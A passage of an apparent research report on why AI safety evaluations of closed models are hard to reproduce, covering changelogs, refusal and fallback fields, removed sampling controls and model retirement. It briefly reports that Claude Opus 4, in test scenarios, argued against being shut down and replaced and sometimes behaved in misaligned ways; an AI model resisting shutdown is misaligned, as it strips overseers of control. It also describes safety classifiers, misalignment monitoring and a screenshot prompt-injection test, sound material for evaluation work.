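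Google's other guidance doesn't match these redirects. A documentation page for Google's cloud platform, where customers can also buy access to Gemini, says that requests for a retired model typically return a 404 error. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer asked whether requests for a retired model would fail or go to a newer one. The reply said that they would fail, and that only the alias gemini-flash-latest redirects. The reply mentions Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in September, so it was posted months after the March redirect had shown otherwise.

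Aliases that Google openly describes as moving are easier to trace. Google recorded on January 21 that gemini-flash-latest had switched to gemini-3-flash-preview, and on May 19 that it had switched to gemini-3.5-flash. A researcher who used the alias and noted the date can look up which model name it stood for.

### The image bug of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later, it announced the fix for the image-encoding bug described in the first section. The announcement is one of the most useful entries in OpenAI's changelog because it gives the date, the two models, the type of input and the direction of the effect. OpenAI also said the fix improved results in both the API and Codex, including for computer use, in which an agent operates a computer by looking at screenshots.

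Researchers can use these details to identify which results to recheck. They should repeat any image test of Sol or Luna run between September 22 and 25. Text-only tests are probably unaffected. A group that compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra on images during those days should withdraw the comparison until it has new data. Researchers need a record of when they sent each request, since the model names did not change. The entry gives a date but no time, so results from September 25 may belong to either version.

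Fixing the bug could make the model appear less safe. Suppose a group tested on September 23 whether Sol would follow malicious instructions hidden in a screenshot, and found that it seldom did. The bug might have prevented the model from reading the instructions, which would have made it look safer than it was. After the fix, the attack could succeed more often even if the model was no more likely to follow malicious instructions it could read. The group could check this by rerunning the test with the same instructions as images and as plain text. If the success rate had risen only for the images, the bug would be the likely explanation. Without the changelog entry, the group might have concluded that OpenAI had weakened the model's safety training.

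OpenAI did not say how much the bug had reduced accuracy or which kinds of images it had affected, so researchers cannot adjust their old figures and have to rerun the tests. It also did not say whether the bug had existed since launch, or whether it had distorted the results that OpenAI published with the models. The cause is unclear too, so researchers do not know whether OpenAI changed the weights or only the software around them. An image encoder is usually a part of the neural network that converts pictures into numbers, but "image encoding" could also mean the ordinary code that resizes and packs an image beforehand.

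Users of OpenAI's apps had even less information. GPT-6 Sol and Luna had been available in ChatGPT Work and Codex since September 22, but OpenAI did not mention the fix in ChatGPT's release notes. The September 25 entry is about a new way to review account sign-ins.

In March, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI updated the model's image encoder to fix a similar bug, which it called small. It said some uses might see better results and told customers, "No action is required." That was reasonable advice about a slight improvement, but researchers who had already measured GPT-5.4's performance on images did need to act, because their results described a version that no longer existed.

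### What the changelogs record

All three companies' changelogs are mostly about new models, features and prices, and these entries are usually precise. For example, OpenAI gave the date and exact size of its 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna. Customers need this information to run their businesses, and a price change is also hard to hide because it appears on the bill.

Changes to the weights behind an existing name appear fairly often in release notes, although the entries can contain little detail, as those for chat-latest do. A company may also leave an update unrecorded until something goes wrong. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI announced in its release notes that it was rolling back a snapshot of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier without adding an entry to those notes.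 Anyone who tested o4-mini in ChatGPT that week may have tested the withdrawn snapshot without knowing it.

Entries about the serving software are much rarer. Between January and November 2026, OpenAI labeled three entries in the API changelog as fixes, and all three were about images. It also announced on February 3 that GPT-5.2 was running about 40% faster and that the weights were unchanged. That rules out a change in weights as the cause of any shift in behavior around that date, but the new software could still have had a small effect, since Thinking Machines showed that adding the same numbers in a different order can be enough to change an answer.

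OpenAI discloses more about such changes in its notes for ChatGPT, sometimes after a delay. On February 4, 2026, it reported that on January 10 it had reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned on the Standard and Light settings. The same change had accidentally reduced reasoning time on the Extended setting, which OpenAI now restored. For more than three weeks, people who chose Extended had received less reasoning without notice. Researchers studying how reasoning time affects safety would have needed that information in January.

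Safety classifiers are almost absent from changelogs. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) contain 39 items from August 1 to September 3. They cover new models, developer tools, prices and one retirement, but none reports a change to the weights, classifiers or routing of an existing model. Anthropic's promise to keep weights fixed would explain the lack of entries about weights. But the notes have entries for August 5 and August 7 and still omit the biology classifier update of August 6, which API customers had to find in a help article.

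OpenAI and Google log new safety features but not adjustments to existing ones. For example, OpenAI announced the misalignment monitoring for GPT-6 Astra when it released the model, but neither its 2026 API changelog nor Google's has an entry about a change to the filters on an older model. The companies probably don't consider such changes worth logging, though both may have left their classifiers alone all year.

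Companies tell API users just as little about the text they add to requests. In October, OpenAI recorded an optional feature that periodically reminds agents of the current time, but it has logged no change in 2026 to text that customers had not asked for. The ChatGPT notes are again more informative. Besides the personality update of January 2026, OpenAI noted in May 2025 that it had improved GPT-4o's system instructions so that the model would use the image generator when asked for a picture. Other entries describe an effect but not how OpenAI achieved it. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had a better sense of the user's local time. OpenAI had probably started to include the time in the text that the model reads, but it could also have retrained the model to use information that was already there.

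Companies sometimes list sampling changes in their changelogs because unannounced changes would break customers' code. Google announced on July 21 that it was phasing out temperature, top_p and top_k, a third setting that limits which tokens a model can pick. Anthropic disclosed in its September 1 notes that text from Claude Fable 5.1 carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies it as machine-written. Such watermarks usually work by slightly favoring some tokens over others. If Anthropic's does, a comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also includes a small difference in sampling. Anthropic tells customers only that they don't need to change their requests.

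Changelogs omit some changes altogether. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), an independent record of edits to Google's documentation, shows that Google first listed the July 28 shutdown of a computer-use model around October 1. Google's changelog has no July entry for the shutdown. Anyone using the model would presumably have seen requests fail within minutes, but a change to a classifier or a hidden prompt causes no such obvious failure.

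For the period between the two GPT-4o tests in Himmelreich's trolley-problem experiment, March 5 to March 14, 2026, OpenAI lists the release of GPT-5.4, new features for its video generator Sora and the fix to GPT-5.4's image encoder, but nothing about GPT-4o. OpenAI seldom logs changes to filters or serving software, so the missing entry is very weak evidence that neither had changed, and it does little to help a researcher explain the experiment's result.

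## What each API response reveals about how it was made

Along with the model's answer, an API response contains fields of information about the request, such as the model's name, the number of tokens and the reason the answer ended. These fields describe one particular answer, while a changelog can only show that something changed on a certain date. Researchers now get more information about safety classifiers and substitute models than they did in 2023, but less about the model's probabilities and the software that runs it.

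### OpenAI's seed and fingerprint

On November 6, 2023, OpenAI introduced two features for developers who wanted repeatable results. The first let a developer send a number, called a seed, that makes the software use the same random numbers each time it picks tokens. The second added a short code, system_fingerprint, to each response. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (OpenAI, 2023) describes the code as an identifier for the combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration behind an answer. The code would change when a developer altered the settings or when OpenAI updated its infrastructure, which might happen a few times a year. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched, outputs would "mostly be identical".

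OpenAI's own demonstration fell short of that. The company asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with the same seed and a temperature of 0. The five responses had the same fingerprint but contained four different texts. They were still more alike than five texts that OpenAI had generated earlier without a seed, at a temperature of 0.7. OpenAI credited the seed, but the lower temperature probably explains the greater similarity, because a seed should make no difference at temperature 0.

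Users saw larger differences. In *Seed param and reproducible output do not work*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone asked GPT-4o mini twice whether a cashew apple is a berry, with the same seed and a temperature of 0. The model gave "no" a probability of 82% on the first call and 38% on the second, when it answered "yes". The post does not include the fingerprints, so the two calls may have reached different configurations. In another thread, *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, a user reported that the fingerprint field was empty.

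A seed cannot solve this problem, because it fixes only the random draw, while the probabilities vary from call to call. The fingerprint was potentially more useful to safety researchers, since a new one would have shown that something had changed. In Himmelreich's trolley-problem experiment, a different fingerprint in the second session would have pointed to a change in OpenAI's systems. An unchanged fingerprint would have been weaker evidence that nothing had changed, because OpenAI's definition of the fingerprint does not mention safety filters.

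OpenAI has since deprecated both features in its Chat Completions API, according to *Create chat completion*, and the page's sample response from GPT-6.2 Astra has no fingerprint. OpenAI recommends the newer Responses API for new projects. *Cancel a response*, a reference page for that API, lists 39 fields in a response object, and neither feature is among them. When a user asked about alternatives in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, another called the seed a "false promise" and suggested setting top_p to one millionth so that the software always takes the most probable token, but GPT-6 Astra does not allow that either.

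### How Anthropic reports a refusal

Anthropic's API responses show whether a safety classifier stopped an answer. When a classifier declines a request, the API returns a success status code and sets the stop_reason field to "refusal", a value Anthropic introduced with the Claude 4 models in 2025. If the model itself decides not to help and explains why, its reply should arrive as ordinary text with the usual value, "end_turn". Researchers who record the field can therefore separate the classifier's refusals from the model's, which the RefusalBench study could do only by inference.

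Another field, stop_details, holds a short explanation and a category.

| Category | Why the classifier declined the request | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | It could enable cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| bio | It could enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | It could help to develop competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | It asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer | Yes |
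| general_harms | It falls under another part of the usage policy | No |
| null | The refusal fits no named category | No |

The charges roughly indicate how accurate the classifiers are. Anthropic resumed billing for these refusals on September 24, 2026, but only in the three categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives". It gives no figures, but the cyber and general_harms classifiers presumably block harmless requests more often.

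The reasoning_extraction category can directly interfere with safety research. Researchers who study deception often ask a model to think in a scratchpad before it answers, so they can compare its reasoning with what it says. Anthropic lists a scratchpad section among the common causes of these refusals. It suggests reading the summaries of the model's thinking that the API can return, but a summary may leave out the sentence the researcher is looking for.

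Anthropic describes the null category as a normal, permanent value, so a breakdown of refusals by category may always include some with no category given. The whole stop_details field is also null when an answer is not a refusal, so a script that checks only for a category would count an uncategorized refusal as an ordinary answer. Anthropic advises customers to check stop_reason instead.

The list of categories has also grown. Anthropic first documented the field on May 28, 2026, with only two named values, cyber and bio, and added reasoning_extraction on June 9. Anthropic's *API versions* allows the company to add values to such lists without releasing a new version of the API. A category that suddenly appears in a researcher's data may therefore reflect a new label, a new classifier or both.

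### When Opus 4.8 answers for Fable 5

Customers who turn on fallback can name up to three substitute models or let Anthropic choose one based on the refusal category. Anthropic does not publish its default choices for each model and may change them, so researchers who need fallback are better off naming the substitute themselves.

Anthropic gives an example in which a customer sends a request to Claude Fable 5 and names Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. A classifier declines the request before Fable 5 writes anything, and Opus 4.8 answers. These are the relevant parts of the response:

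| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| model | claude-opus-4-8 | Opus 4.8 wrote the answer |
| content, first block | A fallback block from claude-fable-5 to claude-opus-4-8, with the trigger "refusal" and the category "cyber" | The cyber classifier caused the switch |
| content, second block | Text | The answer itself |
| stop_reason | end_turn | Opus 4.8 finished normally |
| stop_details | null | The final attempt was not a refusal |
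| usage.iterations, first entry | message, claude-fable-5, 0 output tokens | Fable 5 produced nothing |
| usage.iterations, second entry | fallback_message, claude-opus-4-8, 264 output tokens | Opus 4.8 ran as the fallback |

The two stop fields describe only the last attempt, so they look the same as for any ordinary answer. A script that counts refusals by stop_reason would miss this refusal, and a script that labels results with the requested model's name would attribute the answer to Fable 5. The fallback_message entry alone doesn't show that Opus 4.8 answered. If Opus 4.8 had also declined, the response would contain the same kind of entry, but with "refusal" as the stop_reason.

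Sometimes a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through an answer. If the customer is streaming, which means receiving the text as the model writes it, Opus 4.8 continues from Fable 5's unfinished text, so a single answer can contain text from both models. The first message in the stream has already named Fable 5, so researchers have to look in the fallback block to find the switch. Without streaming, the API discards the unfinished text and Opus 4.8 starts again. Two groups could therefore send identical prompts and get different kinds of answers because only one used streaming, and they might not think to report that setting.

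### Later turns that skip Fable 5

After a fallback, Anthropic's servers can send later turns of the conversation straight to the substitute model, but only if those requests also have fallback turned on. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. The responses to these turns contain no fallback block because no model declined them. Researchers can still recognize these responses by the name in the model field, the fallback_message entry and the lack of an entry for Fable 5.

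If a classifier blocks the third turn of a ten-turn conversation and Opus 4.8 answers from then on, Opus 4.8 writes eight of the ten answers, but only one of them contains a fallback block. Researchers who counted the blocks would conclude that Fable 5 wrote nine answers, when it wrote two. The switch may also be temporary, because Anthropic describes sticky routing as best effort and warns that the API may try the requested model again at any time.

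Fallback could also affect repeated trials. The servers identify a conversation by a hash, a code computed from its earlier text, and apply the routing decision across a customer's whole organization. Trials in an experiment often begin with identical text, and Anthropic does not say whether a fallback in one trial could redirect another with the same opening. If it could, the trials would not be independent, and standard errors like those in the first section would be too small. Leaving fallback off avoids this, because every response is then either an answer from the requested model or a recorded refusal.

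### How 40 fallback answers distort a score

Suppose researchers send 500 separate requests to Fable 5, with fallback on, to measure how often it gives unsafe help. Fable 5 answers 460 of them, 46 unsafely, which is a rate of 10%. The classifiers block the other 40. Opus 4.8 answers those, 24 of them unsafely, a rate of 60%. If the researchers pool all the answers, they get 70 unsafe answers out of 500, or 14%. With $p_F$ as the unsafe rate for Fable 5's answers and $p_O$ as the rate for Opus 4.8's, the error is

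$$p_{\text{pooled}}-p_F=\frac{40}{500}\,(p_O-p_F)=0.08\times(0.60-0.10)=0.04$$

or 4 percentage points. With 40 fallback answers in 500, the error cannot exceed 8 points in either direction. That may sound small, but here the pooled figure overstates Fable 5's rate by two-fifths.

Removing the 40 answers does not make 10% the right figure for every purpose. The classifiers blocked those requests because they looked dangerous, so the remaining 460 are probably easier to answer safely. The correct figure depends on the question:

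| Question | Unsafe answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| What do customers receive with fallback on? | 70 of 500 | 14% |
| What do customers receive with fallback off? | 46 of 500 | 9.2% |
| How often is Fable 5 unsafe when it answers? | 46 of 460 | 10% |
| How often would Fable 5 be unsafe without the classifiers? | 46 to 86 of 500 | 9.2% to 17.2% |

The last question is about the model's own tendencies, and the response fields can only narrow the answer to a range. Fable 5 might have answered all 40 blocked requests safely (the bottom of the range), none of them (the top), or any number in between. Researchers would have to test the model without its classifiers to find out how many.

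### How Inspect records refusals and fallbacks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, publishes open-source evaluation software called Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect changes the stop reason in Anthropic's responses from "refusal" to "content_filter" and keeps the category and explanation.

By default, Inspect scores a refusal like any other output, usually as zero. UK AISI warns that this score is indistinguishable from a genuine failure. Suppose a classifier blocks 40 of 500 hacking tasks and the model solves 345 of the other 460. The model solved 75% of the tasks it attempted, but its reported score would be 345 out of 500, or 69%. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this makes the model look less capable than it is. Researchers can have Inspect raise an error at each refusal instead, but the first error stops the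 whole evaluation unless they change another setting.

Inspect's built-in agents also handle refusals differently. One, deepagent, retries a refused step up to three times by default, while another, react, does not retry. Two groups that tested the same model with different agents could therefore report different refusal rates.

When a fallback model answers, Inspect records the requested model, the model that served the request and the number of requests affected. It also totals the fallbacks for each test item, including any in subagents or graders. This total includes turns that sticky routing sends straight to the fallback model, so it is more reliable than a count of fallback blocks. Researchers can filter by this total to analyze the affected items separately.

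UK AISI writes that once a fallback model has answered, the API does not report why the first model declined, but Anthropic's documentation shows the refusal category in the fallback block, as in the example above. Researchers who need the category should save the raw responses and check whether it appears.

### The loss of temperature and log probabilities

While Anthropic was adding these fields, both companies were removing tools that researchers had used to examine a model's probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says the limits on temperature, top_p and log probabilities described in the first section for GPT-6 Astra apply to every GPT-6 model that reasons before it answers. Customers can turn reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Turning it off apparently makes the settings available again, but a test in that mode may not reflect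 how the model behaves when it reasons.

Anthropic removed temperature, top_p and top_k in API version 2026-10-21. Customers state an API version in every request, and under this one any request that includes one of the three settings returns an error, whichever model they choose. Under earlier versions, only Claude Mythos Preview and models from the 4.7 generation onward reject non-default values, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. On Anthropic's own API, researchers can therefore still set a temperature for Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 by using an earlier version. Anthropic plans to retire Opus 4.5 in January 2027. Its latest software libraries use the new API version by default, so an old script that includes any of these settings may fail with a visible error after an upgrade.

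Log probabilities saved researchers a great deal of sampling. In the cashew example, one response showed that the model gave "no" a probability of 82%. To estimate that figure to within 2 points with 95% confidence by counting answers, a researcher would need

$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\times 0.82\times 0.18}{0.02^2}\approx 1{,}400$$

requests. The probability also changed between calls, which the log probabilities revealed immediately. Without them, the user would have seen only a "no" and then a "yes", which could have been ordinary randomness.

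A higher temperature helped researchers find rare behavior. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and picks the unsafe one 1% of the time at temperature 1. The formula in the first section gives a rate of about 9% at temperature 2, the highest value OpenAI's API accepts. Researchers could find the behavior with far fewer requests and then measure its normal rate at temperature 1. Some newer OpenAI models also reject the n setting, which let researchers get several answers to one prompt from a single request.

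### What no field reports

OpenAI's responses also contain some information about safeguards. OpenAI's *Get a model response* lists error codes for violations of its biology policy and for blocks by its misalignment monitoring. Another field shows which level of cybersecurity access applied to the answer, which matters because OpenAI gives approved security professionals access to different models. OpenAI says the misalignment monitoring covers the Responses API but not Chat Completions, so researchers have to report which API they used.

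None of the 39 fields in OpenAI's Responses object identifies text that the company added, the version of a classifier or the build of the inference software. The instructions field contains only a system or developer message that the customer supplied. Anthropic's refusal guide and 2026 release notes do not describe any such fields. An unexpectedly high input token count can be a sign of added text, but only if the company includes that text in the count.

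When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic returns the category but not the score or threshold behind the decision. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk and returns an error if an organization repeatedly sends high-risk ones, according to its *Safety checks*. The same prompt could therefore succeed for a new customer and fail for a safety group that has sent thousands of dangerous prompts. Some biology and cybersecurity requests also go through an extra check that can delay the answer, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. If the request passes, no listed field records the check.

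Companies can also change an answer without blocking it. For example, Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits. More recently, on November 3, 2026, it announced that the watermark it introduced with Fable 5.1 is also in text from three older models, Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. It added that Sonnet 4.6's text might not carry the watermark when a customer sets a non-default temperature, top_p or top_k. A study that compares Sonnet 4.6 at two temperatures may therefore also be comparing text with and without a watermark. The announcement doesn't mention a response field that shows which answers are watermarked.

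## Model retirement and access for outside researchers

To repeat a test, researchers need the same model, even if they saved every field of every response. Companies often retire closed models within a year or two. They publish retirement dates more consistently than most of the changes described so far, but they write these notices for businesses that have to switch to a newer model, rather than for researchers who need the old one to check a result.

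### How much notice companies give

Before retiring a model, a company usually deprecates it, meaning that it announces the retirement while the model still works. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. The promise does not cover restricted models. Anthropic also lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, which for recent models is a year after release. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, 2026, and should stay available until at least November 9, 2027.

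OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets longer minimums. Generally available models get at least six months, and specialized variants, such as versions for chat or coding, get at least three. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can retire any model faster if safety or compliance requires it.

These policies can change while a study is under way. In August 2026, OpenAI's three-month notice period applied only to specialized variants, but by November it also covered image generation models. OpenAI had given six months' notice for several image models in June, but on November 10 it gave three months' notice for gpt-image-2. Notice periods also don't protect researchers from sudden suspensions, like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks in June.

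The same snapshot can have different retirement dates on different platforms. Anthropic's dates apply to its own API and the cloud services it operates, but Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock, as Google does for the version of Claude it manages. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft retired its Standard deployments of the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on March 31, 2026, and set a retirement date of October 1 for most other deployment types. OpenAI is keeping that snapshot on its own API until January 14, 2027. A research group that lost access through Microsoft could have continued through OpenAI, but switching would have changed the infrastructure around the model partway through the study.

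OpenAI's retirement list is not always a reliable record of which models were available. The August version included a text-to-speech snapshot, gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, among the models OpenAI had shut down on July 23. The November version shows the same snapshot as still usable until January 6, 2027, with a notice date of October 1. These two versions don't establish whether the snapshot worked in August. OpenAI's API can also return a model's shutdown date, which a script could save with each batch of results.

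### Three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both from the API on January 14, 2027. The 92 days' notice was about half the minimum for generally available models. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a post on the trade blog Digital Matters, pointed out that OpenAI gave no reason.

The policy's exception for safety or compliance would permit the shorter period, but OpenAI did not cite it in the notice. The three-month category doesn't apply either, because it covers variants for chat or coding and these are general-purpose models. OpenAI was still giving six months' notice for other models. It did so for GPT-5.1 on October 1, and also for GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialized variant for which the policy requires only three. High costs or falling use might explain the decision, but the policy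 makes no exception for them. Until OpenAI explains it, researchers would be wise to treat six months as its usual practice and plan for less.

In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 and wrote that nothing would change in the API "at this time", hinting that API access might end later. OpenAI shut down the first GPT-4o snapshot in the API on October 23 and will shut down the remaining two in January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to use OpenAI's standard API to investigate why GPT-4o's answers shifted in Himmelreich's trolley-problem experiment.

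OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. Unlike GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Luna reasons by default, so researchers who repeat a study on it are testing a different kind of model.

Fine-tuned versions, which customers trained further on their own data, stop working on the same day. Safety researchers use fine-tuning to study how a small amount of extra training changes a model's behavior. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new organizations in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs after January 6, 2027. Researchers who used the platform will therefore lose the models they trained and be unable to train replacements there.

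### How long models last and how long studies take

The table below compares the lifetimes of six models with typical publication delays from *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), an audit of 40 studies. The newest model in each study was a median of 56 days old when a preprint appeared and 395 days old when a journal article did. Subtracting these figures from a model's lifetime gives the time left for others to repeat the work.

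| Model | Date of snapshot | End of standard API access | Lifetime | Time left after a typical preprint | Time left after a typical journal article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 397 days | 341 days | 2 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 365 days | 309 days | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 427 days | 371 days | 32 days |
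| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 491 days | 435 days | 96 days |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 640 days | 584 days | 245 days |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 891 days | 835 days | 496 days |

Each lifetime starts from the date in the snapshot's name, which can be earlier than the public release, so some are slightly too long. Iacono chose the 40 studies for variety rather than at random. They cover many fields, and safety research may be faster because much of it appears as preprints. Another group has most of a year to run a follow-up to a preprint, but about a month at best for a journal article about one of the Claude models in the table.

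Larger studies suggest that the problem is common in medical research. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that in the second quarter of 2026, studies appeared an average of 6.08 quarters, or about 18 months, after the release of the newest model family they named. That is longer than Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 lasted.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, matched 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical abstracts to the models' retirement dates. In 42% of cases, the company had already retired the model or was due to retire it within two years of publication. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after the model had been retired.

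The 42% figure is now too low. Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o, which accounted for 1,318 of the mentions, as having no retirement date. Once its January 2027 shutdown is included, the share could be as high as 56%, depending on how many of those papers appeared within two years of the shutdown. The team also used a GPT-4o snapshot to extract the model names from the abstracts, so retirement will affect their own study too.

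Keeping the model available would not make every study repeatable. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to repeat 18 software-engineering studies that had used OpenAI models. They could not run 13 of them because the code and data the researchers had shared were too incomplete. Of the other five, two seemed partly reproducible and three did not seem reproducible. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found that only 18.4% of full-text papers state when the evaluation took place. Without that date, a reader cannot use a company's changelog to work out which version the researchers tested.

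Open-weight models avoid retirement only if researchers run them locally. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open models through a commercial host, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. A ninth, from DeepSeek, had failed on all 27 attempts in the saved log. Sarkar later suspected that the test software had not waited long enough for an answer, but could not check because the host had retired the model by then.

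### The withdrawal of Codex in 2023

Notice used to be much shorter. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a code-writing model based on GPT-3 (not the present coding agent of that name). *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, found 96 computer-science preprints that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, probably an undercount. OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5, which performed worse than Codex in some settings. A researcher who got a different result from GPT-3.5 could not have known whether the original paper was wrong or the models differed.

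OpenAI defended itself by saying that Codex had always been a free, limited beta with tight restrictions on use, not one of its widely available models. After the criticism, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would keep supporting Codex for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. But researchers had to apply, and OpenAI offered access only "for a limited period of time" without giving an end date.

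OpenAI's retirement policy has improved. In 2023 it maintained snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for only three months, and it now promises six months' notice before retiring a model. But it promises very little notice for previews, and a free beta like Codex might still count as one.

### Why companies retire models

Anthropic gives cost as its main reason. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly linearly with the number it serves. A rough calculation shows why serving an old model costs so much more than storing it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. To answer requests, the company has to load those weights into the memory of AI chips. If each chip holds 80 gigabytes, the model needs at least

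$$\frac{10^{12}\times 2\ \text{bytes}}{80\times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes per chip}}=25\ \text{chips}$$

whether it has one user or thousands. Ten such models would occupy at least 250 chips that the company could otherwise use for newer ones.

That is the cost of keeping a model ready to answer at any moment. Researchers can often wait, so a company could load an old model for a few days each quarter at a fraction of the cost. Its engineers would still have to keep the model working on current hardware and software, which may be part of the complexity that Anthropic mentions.

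OpenAI gave a different reason in an April 2026 email announcing a large group of retirements. It said it wanted to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer replied that retiring models people had depended on for years did the opposite. Others were upset about losing fine-tuned models that had taken a lot of work. The email also wrongly included a model that OpenAI was keeping, and gave an October shutdown date for another that had already stopped working in March.

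OpenAI may offer dedicated capacity through its sales team to customers who still need a model after its shutdown. It does not publish a price, and probably few academic groups could afford to reserve enough chips for a large model.

### Preserved weights and Claude Opus 3

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. From then on, the promise also covers models in significant internal use. OpenAI's retirement policy contains no such promise.

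Anthropic acknowledges that retirement restricts research on past models, and also describes it as a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred to do this by ethical means, but when the scenario left it none, it engaged in "concerning misaligned behaviors". Anthropic retired Opus 4 in June 2026, so outside researchers can no longer repeat those tests through the standard API.

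Preserved weights help outsiders only if Anthropic lets them use the model, and so far it has announced this for one retired model. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it in the Claude app for paying users and on the API by request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic intends to grant API access "liberally". Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers found the model's character compelling, and it has not committed to doing the same for every model.

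Even if Anthropic brought back every old model, a repeated test might not give the original result. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights ($W$ in the first section's formula), but its November 2025 commitments do not mention the added text, sampling software, classifiers, routing or inference code used with them. A model restored in 2030 would probably run on different chips, with newer code and the safety classifiers then in use. It might also reject settings that the original study used, as Anthropic's latest API version already rejects temperature.

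If Opus 4 gave fewer unsafe answers after a restoration than in 2025, researchers would have the same problem as the group in the first section's worked example. They would be more confident that the weights were unchanged, but they could not test the other explanations because the original service would be gone. The easiest precaution is to send a fixed set of ordinary prompts several hundred times each before a model is retired, and save the answers. If the restored model answers those prompts differently, something in the surrounding system has probably changed.

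Anthropic has also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to preserve the transcripts with its analysis of how people used the model. These records may help researchers study the model's stated preferences, but a list of software versions, classifier settings and added instructions would be more useful for repeating an experiment.

### Research programs and restricted models

Both companies offer outside researchers free or subsidized access. Most of these programs cover models that anyone can already pay to use.

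| Program | Who can apply | What they receive | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Researchers at universities, other research organizations and research nonprofits, in countries where OpenAI offers its API | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months | Public models only; the usual usage policies apply |
| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, as described in 2025 | AI safety and alignment researchers | Free API credits | No nonpublic or experimental models |
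| Anthropic's AI for Science program | Any researcher | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Biology and chemistry researchers limited to Opus-class models for now |
| Anthropic's life sciences access program | Life sciences professionals | Mythos-class models, for research and development | Anthropic is setting it up with the US government |

OpenAI names alignment, robustness, misuse and interpretability (the study of how models work inside) among the areas it wants to support. Most interpretability work requires model weights, which API credits do not provide. The program's description does not mention giving researchers information about classifiers, routing or added text, or access to models after OpenAI shuts them down.

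The program is also slow compared with the pace at which OpenAI retires models. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants wait another four to six weeks for their credits, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. A researcher who applied on the day OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o would have waited until the December review and received the credits at about the time the model shut down. Anthropic's process was faster in 2024, when it asked alignment researchers to email links to their profiles and earlier work with two or three sentences about their plans, and promised a reply within a few business days.

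The larger grants are for people who use AI to do science. Anthropic's AI for Science program offers up to $50,000 per project, with a particular focus on biology and the life sciences. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a separate program for faculty and postdoctoral researchers who want to use ChatGPT in their work. Computer science is an eligible field, so some safety researchers may qualify, but ChatGPT access does not replace API access.

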